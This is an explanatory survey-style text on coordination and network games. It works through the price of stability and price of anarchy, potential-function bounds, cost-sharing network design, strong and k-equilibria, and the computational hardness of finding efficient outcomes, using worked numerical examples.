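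The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose the telephone-style service costs nothing to supply, so the price of 0.16 is all profit, and that profit counts towards welfare. Welfare is then 0.5 at the optimum and 0.384 at the equilibrium. Compared with the earlier case, the loss rises from 0.084 to 0.116, while the ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.30.

Dividing the loss by the optimum's gain over a stated baseline avoids the problem of the zero, although the analyst still has to justify the baseline. If the baseline is an empty conference, the scholars miss a third of the available gain, with or without the sponsor's 10.

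If payoffs cannot be added across people, the only comparison left is whether one outcome is better for somebody and worse for nobody, which economists call a Pareto improvement. This is enough to rank the equilibria of a single network that people join voluntarily. People who join in both a smaller and a larger equilibrium get more in the larger one, and people who join only in the larger one do at least as well as they would by staying out. Farrell and Klemperer note that the largest equilibrium is therefore best for everybody. This assumes that a growing network does not harm the people outside it. The argument also fails for rival networks, since Ann and Ben each preferred a different equilibrium.

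The Pareto test can also miss a large shortfall. Scholar 1 loses by attending no matter who else comes, and scholar 2 loses by attending if scholar 1 stays away. Therefore, no outcome is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium with four attendees, even though that equilibrium yields only two thirds of the optimal welfare.

### Who loses when the total rises

If all six scholars attend instead of four, scholars 3 to 6 gain 1 each, scholar 2 gains 0.1 and scholar 1 loses 0.9. The gainers could compensate scholar 1 and still be better off, but doing so wouldn't change the sum of the payoffs. In the telephone-style service, if everybody is connected, each person with v below 0.16 loses because they must pay more than the service is worth to them.

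The total payoff can change only slightly while individual payoffs change more. Ghiglino and Tabasso (2024), in *Endogenous Identity in a Social Network*, give an example with six people who choose between two social identities, A and B. Each person gets 1 for every neighbour with the same identity. All six start on B, with a total payoff of 16. Then A gains an advantage of 1.5 that doesn't depend on neighbours' choices. A person with only one neighbour switches to A first. That neighbour, who has two other neighbours still on B, switches next, and then no one else does.

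Improving one option has lowered total welfare to 15 because only some people switched to it. The first to switch has gone from 1 to 2.5. The second has gone from 3 to 2.5, but would have had only 2 by staying on B after the first switch. Two people who stayed on B have lost 1 each, and the other two are unaffected. If all six had switched, each would have gained 1.5 and the total would have been 25.

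### How hard it is to compute the optimum

If payoffs depend only on head counts and there are two strategies, the optimum is easy to find. One can rank players by how much more they value the first strategy than the second and, for each possible count, assign that many players from the top of the ranking to the first strategy. With six scholars, there are only seven assignments to compare. With more strategies, one can try every way of dividing the total count among them and, for each division, find the assignment with the highest total standalone value, which is a standard problem with fast solutions. For 100 players and three strategies there are 5,151 divisions. With 20 strategies there are more than 10²¹, so this method soon becomes impractical.

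Finding the optimum is harder when each pair of players has its own benefit from being together. Anshelevich and Sekar show that the problem is then NP-hard with three or more strategies, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem is equivalent to cutting a network into pieces, one for each strategy, while losing as little benefit as possible between players in different pieces. They adapt a fast approximation from earlier work on that cutting problem. It always finds an outcome with at least 85.35% of the optimal welfare, though players may not want to stay at that outcome.

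With two strategies, the optimum is again easy to find, even when benefits differ between pairs. Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Efficient Outcomes in Binary-Action Polymatrix Games*, identify exactly when this is so for games in which each player's payoff is a sum over two-player games with their neighbours. The optimum is easy to find if, for every pair, the joint payoffs in the two outcomes where they match add up to at least as much as those in the two outcomes where they differ. Finding it then means splitting a suitably weighted network in two while cutting the least total weight, which computers can do quickly. For all other families of such games, finding the optimum is NP-hard, except in trivial cases where every pair does best when both players use one particular action, the same for every pair. The hard families include games in which players want to differ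 from their neighbours.

The best equilibrium can be much harder to find than the optimum. *Some coordination problems are harder than others* (2023) shows that finding it is NP-hard even in a simple game where two groups of people prefer different languages and each person must use one language with all their neighbours. For such a game, an analyst can quickly compute the numerator of the price of stability (the optimum) but may be unable to compute the denominator (the best equilibrium).

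## How much is lost even at the best equilibrium

Even when the best equilibrium is hard to find, we can prove that it achieves a certain share of the optimal welfare. Suppose the players start at the optimum and switch strategies one at a time, whenever they gain by it. Each switch raises the potential function, so they end at an equilibrium whose potential is at least as high as the optimum's. If potential is always close to welfare, that equilibrium must also have fairly high welfare.

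Anshelevich and colleagues used this argument for players who share costs. It also works for benefits that grow with the number of players, and the resulting bound depends only on the shape of f.

### A bound for growing benefits

Suppose n players can each join one shared strategy or take an outside option. If k players join, each joiner i gets v_i + f(k). A player i who stays out gets a fixed o_i. Assume that v_i, o_i and f are nonnegative, and that f never falls as k rises. Let F(k) = f(1) + f(2) + … + f(k).

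Let B be the joiners' standalone values plus the outside options of everyone else. With k joiners, welfare and potential are

W = B + k f(k) and Φ = B + F(k).

Since f never decreases, each of the k terms in F(k) is at most f(k). So F(k) ≤ k f(k), and therefore Φ ≤ W.

Let ρ be the largest value of k f(k)/F(k) over all k up to n, ignoring any k where f(k) = 0. Then k f(k) ≤ ρF(k). Because B isn't negative and ρ is at least 1, W is at most ρΦ.

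Let S* be the optimum and S′ the equilibrium that players reach from it. Putting the steps together,

W(S′) ≥ Φ(S′) ≥ Φ(S*) ≥ W(S*)/ρ.

The price of stability is therefore at most ρ. The same steps work for several shared strategies, each with its own f_s, if ρ is the largest of their ratios.

A four-player example shows that the bound can't be improved in general. Let f be 0, 1, 2, 3, with no standalone values, so that ρ = 12/6 = 2. Give the players outside options of 3.01, 2.01, 1.01 and 0.01. If all four join, each gets 3 and welfare is 12. But the first player gets at most 3 by joining, so she stays out whatever the others do. With at most three joiners left, the second player can get at most 2, so she stays out too. The third can then get at most 1 and the fourth 0, so they also stay out. In the only equilibrium, therefore, nobody joins and welfare is 6.04. As the outside options approach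 3, 2, 1 and 0, the ratio approaches 2.

The same construction works for any f. Suppose k maximizes k f(k)/F(k), and k players have outside options just above f(k), f(k − 1), and so on down to f(1). They all leave, one by one, and welfare falls from k f(k) to little more than F(k).

This unravelling happens only when players have different outside options. Suppose all n players are identical, with no standalone value and an outside option of o. If k of them do better in total by joining, then f(k) is above o, and so is f(n). The total payoff is then highest when everyone joins, and nobody gains by leaving. The optimum is therefore an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1.

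### Why the shape of the benefit matters

On a graph of f, the product k f(k) is the area of a rectangle with width k and height f(k), and F(k) is the area under the steps of f inside that rectangle. The bound is large when the steps stay low for most of the width and rise sharply at the end.

| Benefit with 1, 2, 3 and 4 joiners | 4f(4) | F(4) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
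| 0, 1, 4, 9 | 36 | 14 | 2.57 |
| 0, 0, 0, 3 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

If f is a straight line starting from f(1) = 0, the steps fill exactly half the rectangle and the ratio is always 2. If f is concave, meaning each additional joiner adds no more than the one before, its graph lies on or above the straight line from f(1) to f(k). The steps then fill at least half the rectangle, so the bound is at most 2.

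The loss can be larger if each newcomer adds more than the last. For f(k) = (k − 1)^p with p at least 1, the bound is at most p + 1. With m = k − 1, the sum 1^p + 2^p + … + m^p is at least m^(p+1)/(p + 1) + m^p/2, because the trapezoid rule overestimates the area under a convex curve. Because p ≥ 1, that is at least (m + 1)m^p/(p + 1), which equals k f(k)/(p + 1). With p = 2, the ratio is 2.57 for four players and 2.98 for a hundred, and it approaches 3 as the number of players grows.

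The worst case is a benefit that arrives only when all n players join. Then F(n) = f(n), and the ratio is n. It can't be larger, because F(k) always includes f(k). In the last row of the table, one player with an outside option of 3.01 stays out, so the other three lose the benefit too. If their outside options are 0.01 each, welfare falls from 12 to 3.04.

So how much welfare can be lost at the best equilibrium depends heavily on how many users a service needs before it becomes useful. If a messaging service is already fairly useful with a few contacts, its best equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare. A safety standard that works only if every firm adopts it has no such guarantee.

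### Applying the bound to the two examples

The bound assumes that no standalone value is negative, but some are in the scholars' conference. Scholar 1, for example, gets 1 − 4.4 = −3.4 from attending, leaving aside the value of company. We can meet the assumption by adding 3.4 to her payoff whether or not she attends, which treats the money she saves by staying at home as an outside option. Similar additions for scholars 2, 3 and 4 bring the total added to 7.6 and change nobody's choice. Welfare is then 17.2 at the optimum and 14 at the equilibrium, so the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.23, well below the bound of 2.

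A bound on the absolute loss avoids this adjustment. Since W(S′) ≥ Φ(S′) ≥ Φ(S*), the loss can't exceed W(S*) − Φ(S*), which is k f(k) − F(k) at the optimal number of joiners. This holds even if standalone values are negative. For six scholars the bound is 15 − 7.5 = 7.5, while the actual loss is 3.2. The difference of 4.3 arises because the potential rises by 1.3 as scholars 1 and 2 withdraw, and welfare at the equilibrium is 3 above the potential.

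The telephone-style service multiplies v by z instead of adding a common benefit, so the formula for ρ doesn't apply. If we still count the cost p as money that people keep when they stay out, connecting everybody gives welfare of 0.5 per head. At p = 0.25, the largest equilibrium has half the population connected and gives 0.3125, for a ratio of 1.6. If the cost rises slightly, that equilibrium disappears and everyone keeps about 0.25, so the ratio jumps to about 2. It falls as the cost rises further, reaching 1 at p = 0.5, when the full network is no longer worth more than the money.

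### Sharing the cost of a network

In the game that Anshelevich and colleagues studied, each player needs to connect two points in a network and chooses a path between them. Every link has a fixed cost c, which its k users split equally, so each pays c/k. These are costs, so the optimum now goes in the denominator of both ratios.

A link with k users contributes c + c/2 + … + c/k to the potential. This is c H(k), where H(k) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k. For any link in use, H(k) lies between 1 and H(n), so the potential is at least the total cost and at most H(n) times the total cost. Moves that save a player money lower the potential. Starting from the cheapest network S*, players therefore reach an equilibrium S′ with

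cost(S′) ≤ Φ(S′) ≤ Φ(S*) ≤ H(n) × cost(S*).

H(n) grows slowly. It is 2.08 for four players, 5.19 for a hundred and 14.4 for a million.

Anshelevich and colleagues also give an example that reaches this bound when each link carries traffic in only one direction. All players start from the same place. Player i can take a private route costing 1/i or a shared route costing slightly more than 1. The total cost is lowest when everyone takes the shared route. But player n would then pay slightly more than 1/n, so she switches to her private route. The next player now pays slightly more than 1/(n − 1) and also leaves, and so on until the shared route is empty. The only equilibrium is for all players to take their private routes, at a total cost of H(n).

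As with the conference, the ratio depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. If 100 players each value a connection at 1, the equilibrium costs 5.19 times as much as the optimum, but the net benefit is about 99 at the optimum and 94.81 at the equilibrium, a ratio of only 1.04.

The harmonic bound still holds if a link's total cost rises with the number of users at a decreasing rate, as with bulk discounts. It also holds when players have preferences among paths, such as a dislike of long routes. If each link's delay also grows in proportion to its number of users, the bound doubles to 2H(n).

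Following the proof, a network operator could try proposing the cheapest network and letting users adjust, but Anshelevich and colleagues show that the number of adjustments can grow exponentially with the number of users. They also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium costs less than a given amount.

### The worst equilibrium and joint moves

The worst equilibrium can cost far more. Suppose n players can each use either of two parallel links, one costing 1 and the other costing n. If they all share the expensive link, each pays 1. A player who moved to the cheap link alone would also pay 1, so nobody gains by moving, and this equilibrium costs n times the optimum. No equilibrium costs more than that, because each player could switch to her path in the cheapest network and, even paying for it alone, would pay at most the price of that whole network.

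If the players could move together, they would all switch to the cheap link and pay 1/n each. In a strong equilibrium, no group of any size can change strategies together so that every member gains, so the expensive equilibrium is not strong. Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2007) prove in *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games* that every strong equilibrium costs at most H(n) times the optimum.

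The proof compares a strong equilibrium with the cheapest network. If all n players moved to their paths in that network, at least one of them, say player n, would not save money, because otherwise the equilibrium would not be strong. So in the equilibrium she pays no more than her share of the cheapest network when all n players use it. If only the other n − 1 players moved, at least one of them would not save money either. That player pays no more than her share when only those n − 1 players use the cheapest network, since player n's presence on some of the links could only lower that share. Repeating this with one fewer player each time gives a limit on what each player pays. These limits add up to the potential of the cheapest network, which is at most H(n) times its cost.

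If only groups of up to k of the n players can coordinate, Epstein and colleagues find that the worst equilibrium that no such group would abandon together costs at most (n/k)H(k) times the optimum. It can cost n/k times the optimum. Suppose all n players share a link costing n/k when they could share one costing 1. Each pays 1/k, and k players who switched together would also pay 1/k each, so no group of up to k players gains by switching. With 100 players and groups of up to ten, the worst case is between 10 and 29.3 times the optimum.

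A strong equilibrium may not exist. In one example, each of two players must use her own link, which costs 3. Each also needs a second connection, and can either buy a private link for 2 or pay 1 to reach the other player's link and share it. If both buy private links, each pays 5. If only one shares, she pays 3 + 1 + 1.5 = 5.5. If both share, each pays 1.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 4, but either could then pay 3.5 by buying a private link instead. The game is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only equilibrium is for both to buy private links, and this is not a strong equilibrium because both would pay less if they switched to sharing together.

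Allowing players to move together can even make the best stable outcome worse. Epstein and colleagues change the example with private routes by replacing the two cheapest ones with a single joint route for those two players. Suppose there are four players, the joint route costs 1/2, the other two players have private routes costing 1 and 1/2, and the route open to everyone still costs slightly more than 1. It is now an equilibrium for all four to share that route, because a player who moved to the joint route alone would pay 1/2 instead of about 1/4. But if the pair move together, they pay 1/4 each and save a little. The other two then switch to their private routes, one after the other. The only strong equilibrium therefore costs 2, almost twice the optimum.

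### Networks with two-way links

The example that reaches H(n) fails if traffic can run both ways. Its shared route leads to a junction, and free links run from there to each player's destination. With two-way links, everyone could take player n's private route to her destination, go back along her free link to the junction, and continue from there. The whole network would cost only 1/n, and no player would want to switch routes.

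Even the best equilibrium can cost more than the cheapest network. Anshelevich and colleagues give an example in which two players need to reach the same point. Each has a direct link costing 2, and a link between the players costs slightly more than 1. In the cheapest network, one player goes through the other and they split the cost of the direct link they share, for a total of about 3. But the player who takes the longer path pays 1 for her half of the shared link and slightly more than 1 for the link between them, so she prefers her own direct link at 2. At equilibrium both players use their direct links and the total is 4, about 4/3 of the minimum. Anshelevich and colleagues prove that this ratio can't exceed 4/3 for two players with one endpoint in common.

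For larger groups there is a wide gap between the proven bounds and the worst known examples.

| Two-way network | Upper bound for n players | Worst known example |
|---|---|---|
| Any pairs of endpoints | H(n/2) plus a vanishing amount | 2.245 |
| All players share one endpoint | proportional to log n / log log n | 1.862 |
| Shared endpoint, a player at every node | a constant | 1.818 |

The bound in the first row comes from *An H_{n/2} Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani, 2014). It is about 0.69 below H(n) when n is large. The proof compares the equilibrium with the lowest potential to the optimum and to n other outcomes, one for each player. In a given player's outcome, everyone travels through the cheapest network to that player's starting point, follows her equilibrium path, and then travels through the cheapest network to their own destination.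 None of these outcomes can have a lower potential than the equilibrium, so each one limits how much the equilibrium can cost.

However, Kawase and Makino showed that the equilibrium with the lowest potential can have a cost that grows without limit relative to the optimum as the network grows, even with a player at every node. *The Price of Stability for Undirected Broadcast Network Design* (Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli, 2013) therefore proves the constant bound in the last row by choosing the order of moves carefully. When a player adds a link that is not in the cheapest network, anyone who joins her on it pays at most half its cost. If nearby players were paying similar amounts before, they gain by rerouting through her and giving up extra links of their own. Extra links of similar cost therefore end up far apart, which leaves room for only a few.

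*On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games* (Freeman, Haney and Panigrahi, 2016) extended the constant bound from networks with a player at every node to networks where some nodes have no player, as long as no link joins two such nodes. The paper describes the constant for the original case as large. It is still unknown whether a constant bound holds for all networks in which the players share an endpoint. These appear to be the best published bounds as of December 2026.

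When players send different amounts of traffic and pay in proportion to their use, there is no constant bound on the ratio of the best equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost, even for two-way links. *On the value of coordination in network design* contains examples in which this ratio is proportional to log W / log log W, where W is the players' total weight. The known upper bound is proportional to log W.

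### When only one player enjoys the company

Joint benefits can also differ from pair to pair, as in the games of Anshelevich and Sekar. If each pair splits its benefit equally, the price of stability with m strategies is at most 2 − 1/m. This is slightly better than 2 because players can share any strategy with others, whereas the four players with outside options could only leave to be alone.

The improvement is possible because all the players can be put on the strategy with the highest total standalone value. They then get all the possible benefits of company, plus at least 1/m of the standalone value they would get if each had their favourite strategy. The optimum can't have greater benefits of company than this arrangement, so it must have at least as much standalone value. The players therefore gain less by leaving the optimum for their favourites than the four players did.

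In the example of Ann and Ben, sharing a messaging service was worth 2 to each, and the price of stability was 7/6 when each person's favourite service had a standalone value of 3 to them. If that value is just above 2, they still choose different services, for a total of about 4, although sharing would give about 6. As the value falls towards 2, the price of stability approaches 3/2, the largest possible with two strategies.

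If benefits are one-sided, the ratio can rise to m. Anshelevich and Sekar give an example with as many players as strategies. With four of each, player 1 gets 1 from strategy 1 and another 1 for each player who shares whatever strategy she chooses. Players 2, 3 and 4 each get 0.02 from the strategy with their own number, and 0.01 from sharing any strategy with player 1.

If all four choose strategy 1, player 1 gets 4 and the others get 0.01 each, for a total of 4.03. But each of the others can get 0.02 by switching to their own strategy, so they leave. Player 1 then gets 1 whether she stays or follows one of them. In the best equilibrium she follows one of them, for a total of 1.07, so the ratio of the two totals is 3.77. As the small payoffs shrink towards zero, this ratio approaches 4.

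When one of the others leaves, that player gains 0.01 and player 1 loses 1. With equal splits, a player who leaves gives up as much company as the others lose, so leaving is worthwhile only if the player gains a comparable amount elsewhere. Here, a tiny preference is enough. Choosing the best equilibrium hardly helps, because it gives 1.07, compared with 1.06 for the worst.

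## How much is lost at the worst equilibrium, and what joint moves change

Players may settle at a worse equilibrium even when a good one exists. How much they can lose depends largely on the payoff the first player to leave would get.

### Stuck on the worse strategy

Suppose n identical players choose between strategies A and B, with payoffs f_A(k) and f_B(k) that depend on the number k choosing the same strategy and never fall as k grows. Suppose also that everybody does better if all choose A than if all choose B, so f_A(n) > f_B(n). When everybody chooses B, each player gets f_B(n), and a player who switches to A alone gets f_A(1). Everybody choosing B is therefore an equilibrium whenever f_B(n) ≥ f_A(1), however much better off they would all be with A.

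The price of anarchy is at most f_A(n)/f_A(1). At any equilibrium each player gets at least f_A(1), because otherwise she would move to A, and no player can get more than f_A(n). The price of anarchy equals this bound when f_B(n) = f_A(1).

For example, suppose there are ten players, with f_A(k) = 1 + 0.5(k − 1) and f_B(k) = 0.1k. If all ten use B, each gets 1, and nobody gains by switching to A alone, which also pays 1. If all ten use A, each gets 5.5, so the price of anarchy is 5.5. The price of stability is 1 because this best outcome is also an equilibrium, since a player who left A would get only 0.1 on B.

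With a hundred players and f_B(k) = 0.01k, the ratio rises to 50.5. A larger population makes A more valuable once everybody uses it, but doesn't make it more attractive to the first user. If A's benefit levels off, as with f_A(k) = 2 − 1/k, the ratio stays below 2 for any number of players.

### When any agreement is equally good

In the games of Anshelevich and Sekar, the benefit two players get from choosing the same strategy doesn't depend on which strategy it is. Players then lose less by being stuck on the worse strategy. Suppose each of the ten players gets 0.5 for every other player on the same strategy, and those who choose A get an additional 1 regardless of what others do. If everybody is on B, each gets 4.5 instead of 5.5, a ratio of only 1.22.

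Anshelevich and Sekar prove that the price of anarchy in such games is at most m, the number of strategies, if standalone values and benefits are never negative and every player can choose every strategy. At an equilibrium, no strategy would give a player more than her present payoff while everybody else stays put. The sum of what she would get from each of the m strategies is therefore at most m times that payoff.

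The sum contains her standalone value for every strategy and her benefit from every other player exactly once, because each of them is on exactly one strategy. She cannot get more than this in any outcome, including the optimum. So every player gets at least 1/m of what she would get at the optimum, and summing over players gives the bound. Anshelevich and Sekar state the argument for a player who picks a strategy at random, and their bound also covers equilibria in which players randomise.

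Their example of a coordination failure comes close to this limit. Several firms each have a different favourite location. A firm gets 1 for being at its favourite and 1 for every other firm at the same location. With ten firms, if each goes to its own favourite, the total is 10. A firm that joined another would give up 1 and gain 1, so none has a reason to move. If all ten share one firm's favourite location, each gets 9 for the other firms there and that firm gets 1 more, for a total of 91. The ratio of the two totals is 9.1, and the bound is 10.

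### When the loss has no limit

The proof fails if some options are not open to every player. Suppose each player chooses between a private option, open to nobody else, and a common one, and gets 1 for each other player on the same option. If all choose their private options, everybody gets 0, and a player who switched alone to the common option would still get 0. This is therefore an equilibrium with zero welfare, so the price of anarchy is infinite. *Coordination Games on Graphs* (Apt, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2015) shows that private options can have this effect even if each player cares only about certain others, whatever the pattern of ties between them.

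This equilibrium is fragile because the players are indifferent about leaving it. If the common option were worth even 0.01 to a lone user, one player would move there and the rest would follow. The empty telephone network is much harder to escape, because the first of the ten households to connect would lose 9.

A threshold has the same effect as a large loss for the first mover. *Blockchain Participation Games with Upfront Contribution Commitment* (Zhang, 2026) studies a blockchain, which is a ledger that many computers maintain together. The blockchain needs enough users to do work such as voting. Each user can stay out, register, or register and commit computing capacity. A lottery then selects each user with some probability, and the task succeeds if enough of the selected users have committed capacity. Success benefits everybody, including those who stayed out, but users pay for registration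 and capacity whether or not the lottery selects them.

Suppose there are three users, the lottery selects each with probability 1/2, and the task needs two selected contributors. Success is worth 10 to each user, and committing costs each contributor 2. If all three commit, the task succeeds half the time and each gets 5 − 2 = 3. A user who withdrew would save 2 but cut the chance of success to a quarter, leaving her with 2.5. Full commitment is therefore an equilibrium, and its welfare of 9 is the optimum. No commitment is also an equilibrium, with welfare 0, because a user who committed alone would pay 2 for a task that could not succeed. The price of stability is therefore 1 and the price of anarchy is infinite.

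Zhang proves that when the threshold is two or more, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Rewards paid only on success do not remove it, because a lone contributor cannot earn them. Chaidos, Kiayias and Markakis (*Blockchain Participation Games*, 2023) had found the same equilibrium in an earlier model, in which contributors pay for the task itself only if the lottery selects them. Zhang finds that when the threshold is one, a large enough reward for selected contributors leaves only one equilibrium, in which everyone contributes.

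Payoffs that rise and then fall can produce an unlimited loss even when there is only one equilibrium. *Cities at Play* (Gairing, Vetta and Zhao, 2026) models people choosing between neighbourhoods. A neighbourhood with too few residents cannot support shops and schools, and one with too many is congested and noisy.

Suppose two neighbourhoods, Red and Blue, each have room for the whole population. Living in either is worth 0.01 if it is empty, 1 if half the population lives there and 0 if everybody does, changing linearly in between. The population divides equally and everybody gets 1. An improvement then makes Blue worth 0.02 more at every population size. Residents of Red get 1 but could get 1.02 in Blue, so some move. When 40% are left in Red, they get 0.802 and residents of Blue get 0.82. Both neighbourhoods are now worse, but Blue is still ahead, so people continue to move. In the end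 everybody lives in Blue and gets 0.02, while empty Red offers only 0.01.

An equal split would now give an average of 1.01, so the ratio is 1.01/0.02 = 50.5. In general, if an empty Red is worth δ and the improvement adds 2δ, the ratio is (1 + δ)/(2δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks. Gairing and colleagues compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes every driver's journey longer. Each person who moves from Red to Blue harms the people left in Red, which has too few residents, and the people already in Blue, which has too many.

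### Letting groups move together

Many of these bad equilibria depend on players having to move one at a time. A k-equilibrium is an outcome from which no group of at most k players can all gain by switching together. An ordinary equilibrium is a 1-equilibrium, and a strong equilibrium is an n-equilibrium. Raising k rules out more outcomes, so the worst remaining equilibrium, if there is one, is no worse than before.

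In the telephone game, k connected households each get 2k − 11. Starting from the empty network, five households that connected together would lose 1 each, but six would gain 1 each. The empty network is therefore a 5-equilibrium but not a 6-equilibrium. The price of anarchy stays infinite if at most five households can sign up together, but drops to 1 if six can, because only the full network is then stable.

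*Social Welfare in Battery Charging Games* (2025) finds a similar jump. In a game with T > 2 time steps, the ratio can be infinite if groups of up to T − 2 players can move together. The ratio is at most T if groups of T − 1 can move together and prices rise over time.

Letting pairs move together is enough to rule out the worst equilibrium for the ten firms. Two firms that move together to a third firm's location get 2 each instead of 1, so the scattered outcome is not a 2-equilibrium. The only other equilibria have all ten firms in one place, so the ratio falls from 9.1 to 1. Pairs also rule out the worst equilibrium for the three blockchain users, because two who commit together succeed a quarter of the time and gain 0.5 each.

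Joint moves do not help the six scholars, because agreeing to move together does not compensate scholar 1 for attending. She loses by attending no matter who else comes, scholar 2 will not come without her, and the four who attend would lose by leaving. The equilibrium with four attending is therefore strong, and the ratio stays at 1.5 however large the groups that move together.

In the neighbourhood game, allowing joint moves leaves no stable outcome. When everybody lives in Blue, half the population could move to Red together and get 1 each instead of 0.02. But individuals would then move back to Blue, because an equal split is not an equilibrium.

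Joint moves can also upset a good equilibrium, though not the blockchain equilibrium. Zhang proves that whenever full contribution is an equilibrium, it is a strong equilibrium. A group that stops contributing can only reduce the number of contributors, so no member does better than she would by stopping alone. This reasoning does not apply to two rival messaging services, because people who switch together can still message each other.

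### A bound for groups of any size

Apt and colleagues calculate how the worst case changes with group size in a simple game. Each player chooses from a set of colours, which may differ between players, and some players are linked as neighbours. A player's payoff is the number of neighbours who choose her colour. For example, the colours could be phone companies, with each customer caring only about which companies her friends use. If all players are linked to one another, the payoff is count-dependent, with f(k) = k − 1.

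Private colours make the price of anarchy infinite in this game, as described above. For k of 2 or more, Apt and colleagues prove that a k-equilibrium, if there is one, satisfies

optimal welfare / welfare at the k-equilibrium ≤ 2(n − 1)/(k − 1).

*Efficient Equilibria in Polymatrix Coordination Games* (Rahn and Schäfer, 2015) gives the version of the proof that is easiest to follow. A link is matched if the players at its two ends choose the same colour. Each matched link gives 1 to each of these players, so welfare is twice the number of matched links.

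If any k players at a k-equilibrium all switched to the colours they have at the optimum, at least one of them would not gain, because no group of k players can all gain by switching together. After the switch, she would get at least 1 for each of her links to another group member that is matched at the optimum, so her payoff at the k-equilibrium is at least the number of those links.

With her set aside, the same argument applies to the remaining k − 1 players, then to k − 2, and so on. This counts each within-group link that is matched at the optimum exactly once, when the first of its two players is set aside. So the group's total payoff at the k-equilibrium is at least the number of such links.

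Finally, average over all groups of k players. A random group contains a given player with probability k/n, and both ends of a given link with probability k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1)). If W is welfare at the k-equilibrium and W* is the optimum, which has W*/2 matched links, then

(k/n) W ≥ [k(k − 1)/(n(n − 1))] × W*/2.

Rearranging gives the bound, which is listed below for 101 players next to the largest ratio that Apt and colleagues show is possible.

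| Largest group that can move together | Upper bound on the ratio | Ratio reached by an example |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 199 |
| 11 | 20 | 19 |
| 51 | 4 | 3 |
| 101 | 2 | 2 |

In large populations the bound depends on the share of players who can move together. If half of them can, the ratio is at most about 4, whether there are a hundred players or a million. Agreements between pairs give almost no guarantee in a population of 101.

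In the example for groups of 11, 11 core players are linked to one another and to each of 90 other players, who have no other links. Core players can choose red or green, and the others can choose blue or green. If everybody chooses green, each core player gets 100 and each of the others gets 11, for a total of 2,090. If the core players choose red and the others choose blue, each core player gets 10 and the others get nothing, for a total of 110. The ratio of the two totals is 19.

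No group of up to 11 players can improve on the second outcome. If the members of such a group all switch to green, they match only each other. A core player then matches at most ten others, and she already matches ten. A group with no core players has no links among its members, so they would match no one.

Even when all players can move together, an equilibrium may lose half of the optimal welfare. Suppose four players sit in a ring, and each gets 1 for every neighbour who chooses the same colour. Players 1, 2 and 3 can choose red or blue, but player 4 can choose only red. If the first three choose blue, player 2 gets 2, players 1 and 3 get 1 each and player 4 gets 0, for a total of 4. If all four chose red, each would get 2, for a total of 8. Player 2 cannot gain by switching to red because she already matches both neighbours. If players 1 and 3 switch without her, alone or together, they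 match only player 4 and still get 1 each. The blue outcome is therefore a strong equilibrium, since no group can switch in a way that makes all its members better off.

This loss arises because a group moves only if every member gains. If all the players wanted to maximise total welfare, player 2 would switch. Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues (2023) study such systems, including teams of robots, in *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games*. In these systems, a k-equilibrium exists for every k, and the team always reaches the optimum when all its members can move together.

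A group could also be allowed to move whenever some members gain and none loses. Player 2 would then go along with the others. But Apt and colleagues show that this rule can leave even three players without a stable outcome. For example, the players could form a chain with one end fixed on red, the other fixed on blue, and a middle player who can choose either. The middle player gets 1 on either colour, so she is always willing to switch to benefit the neighbour she doesn't match.

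### Joint moves that do harm or never end

A joint move can lower welfare. In an example from Apt and colleagues, the players in a group are all linked to one another, and each also has friends outside the group who can choose only one colour. Suppose the group has five players, and each matches three such friends of her own. Each of the five gets 3, and none of them matches another. If all five switch to a common colour that none of the friends has, each matches the other four and gets 4 instead of 3. But the fifteen friends lose 1 each, so total welfare falls from 30 to 20.

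This cannot happen if the whole game has only two colours. When a group switches, every member changes to the other colour, so each link inside the group stays matched or unmatched as before. Any gain must come from links to outsiders, who gain equally. Every joint move in which all members gain therefore raises welfare, so the optimum is a strong equilibrium.

With more colours, 2-equilibria always exist. If two players both gain from a joint move, they gain at least 2 in total, because payoffs are whole numbers. At most 2 of this gain can come from a newly matched link between them. The rest comes from their links to outsiders, who together gain the same amount. The outsiders therefore don't lose overall, and total welfare rises by at least 2. Profitable moves by single players also raise welfare, so a sequence of profitable moves by one or two players at a time must end at a 2-equilibrium.

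Three players who are all linked can create three matched links among themselves, worth 6 to them in total. If each gives up a match with an outsider to do this, the three players gain 3 and the outsiders lose 3, so welfare does not rise and such moves can cycle. Apt and colleagues give a game with ten players and four colours that has no 3-equilibrium, meaning that from every outcome some group of at most three players gains by moving. Six of the players sit at the corners of an octahedron, each with two colours to choose from, and the other four have fixed colours. Four of the octahedron's triangles can each become a single colour, but only one at a time.

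Strong equilibria exist in some important cases. If every player is linked to every other player, so that only the number of players on each colour matters, every sequence of joint moves that benefit everyone who moves eventually ends. The same is true if the links form no closed loops.

Checking whether an outcome is a k-equilibrium can also be difficult. Apt and colleagues prove that the problem is co-NP-complete when k is part of the input, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. They construct games in which a group of k players gains from switching only if all k are linked to one another. Checking the outcome then means searching a network for such a group, which is a well-known hard problem.

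For a small fixed k, one can check every group. This becomes impractical as k grows, since 101 players form 166,650 groups of three but about 2 × 10²⁹ groups of 51. However, Rahn and Schäfer show that it is easy to check whether an equilibrium is strong. For each colour, one starts with everybody who could switch to it, removes anyone who would not gain if the whole group switched, and repeats until nobody else is removed. The equilibrium is strong if nobody is left for any colour. Otherwise, the players left for a colour can all gain by switching to it together. This method does not work with a limit on group size, because the remaining group may be too large.

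### Unequal ties and personal preferences

Rahn and Schäfer extend the game to links of different strengths, since some friends matter more than others, and add standalone values, since people may prefer one phone company for reasons of their own. Each link must still be worth the same to both people it connects, and no payoff can be negative. The bound of 2(n − 1)/(k − 1) still holds, and the proof is almost the same, with the strength of each link replacing the number of links.

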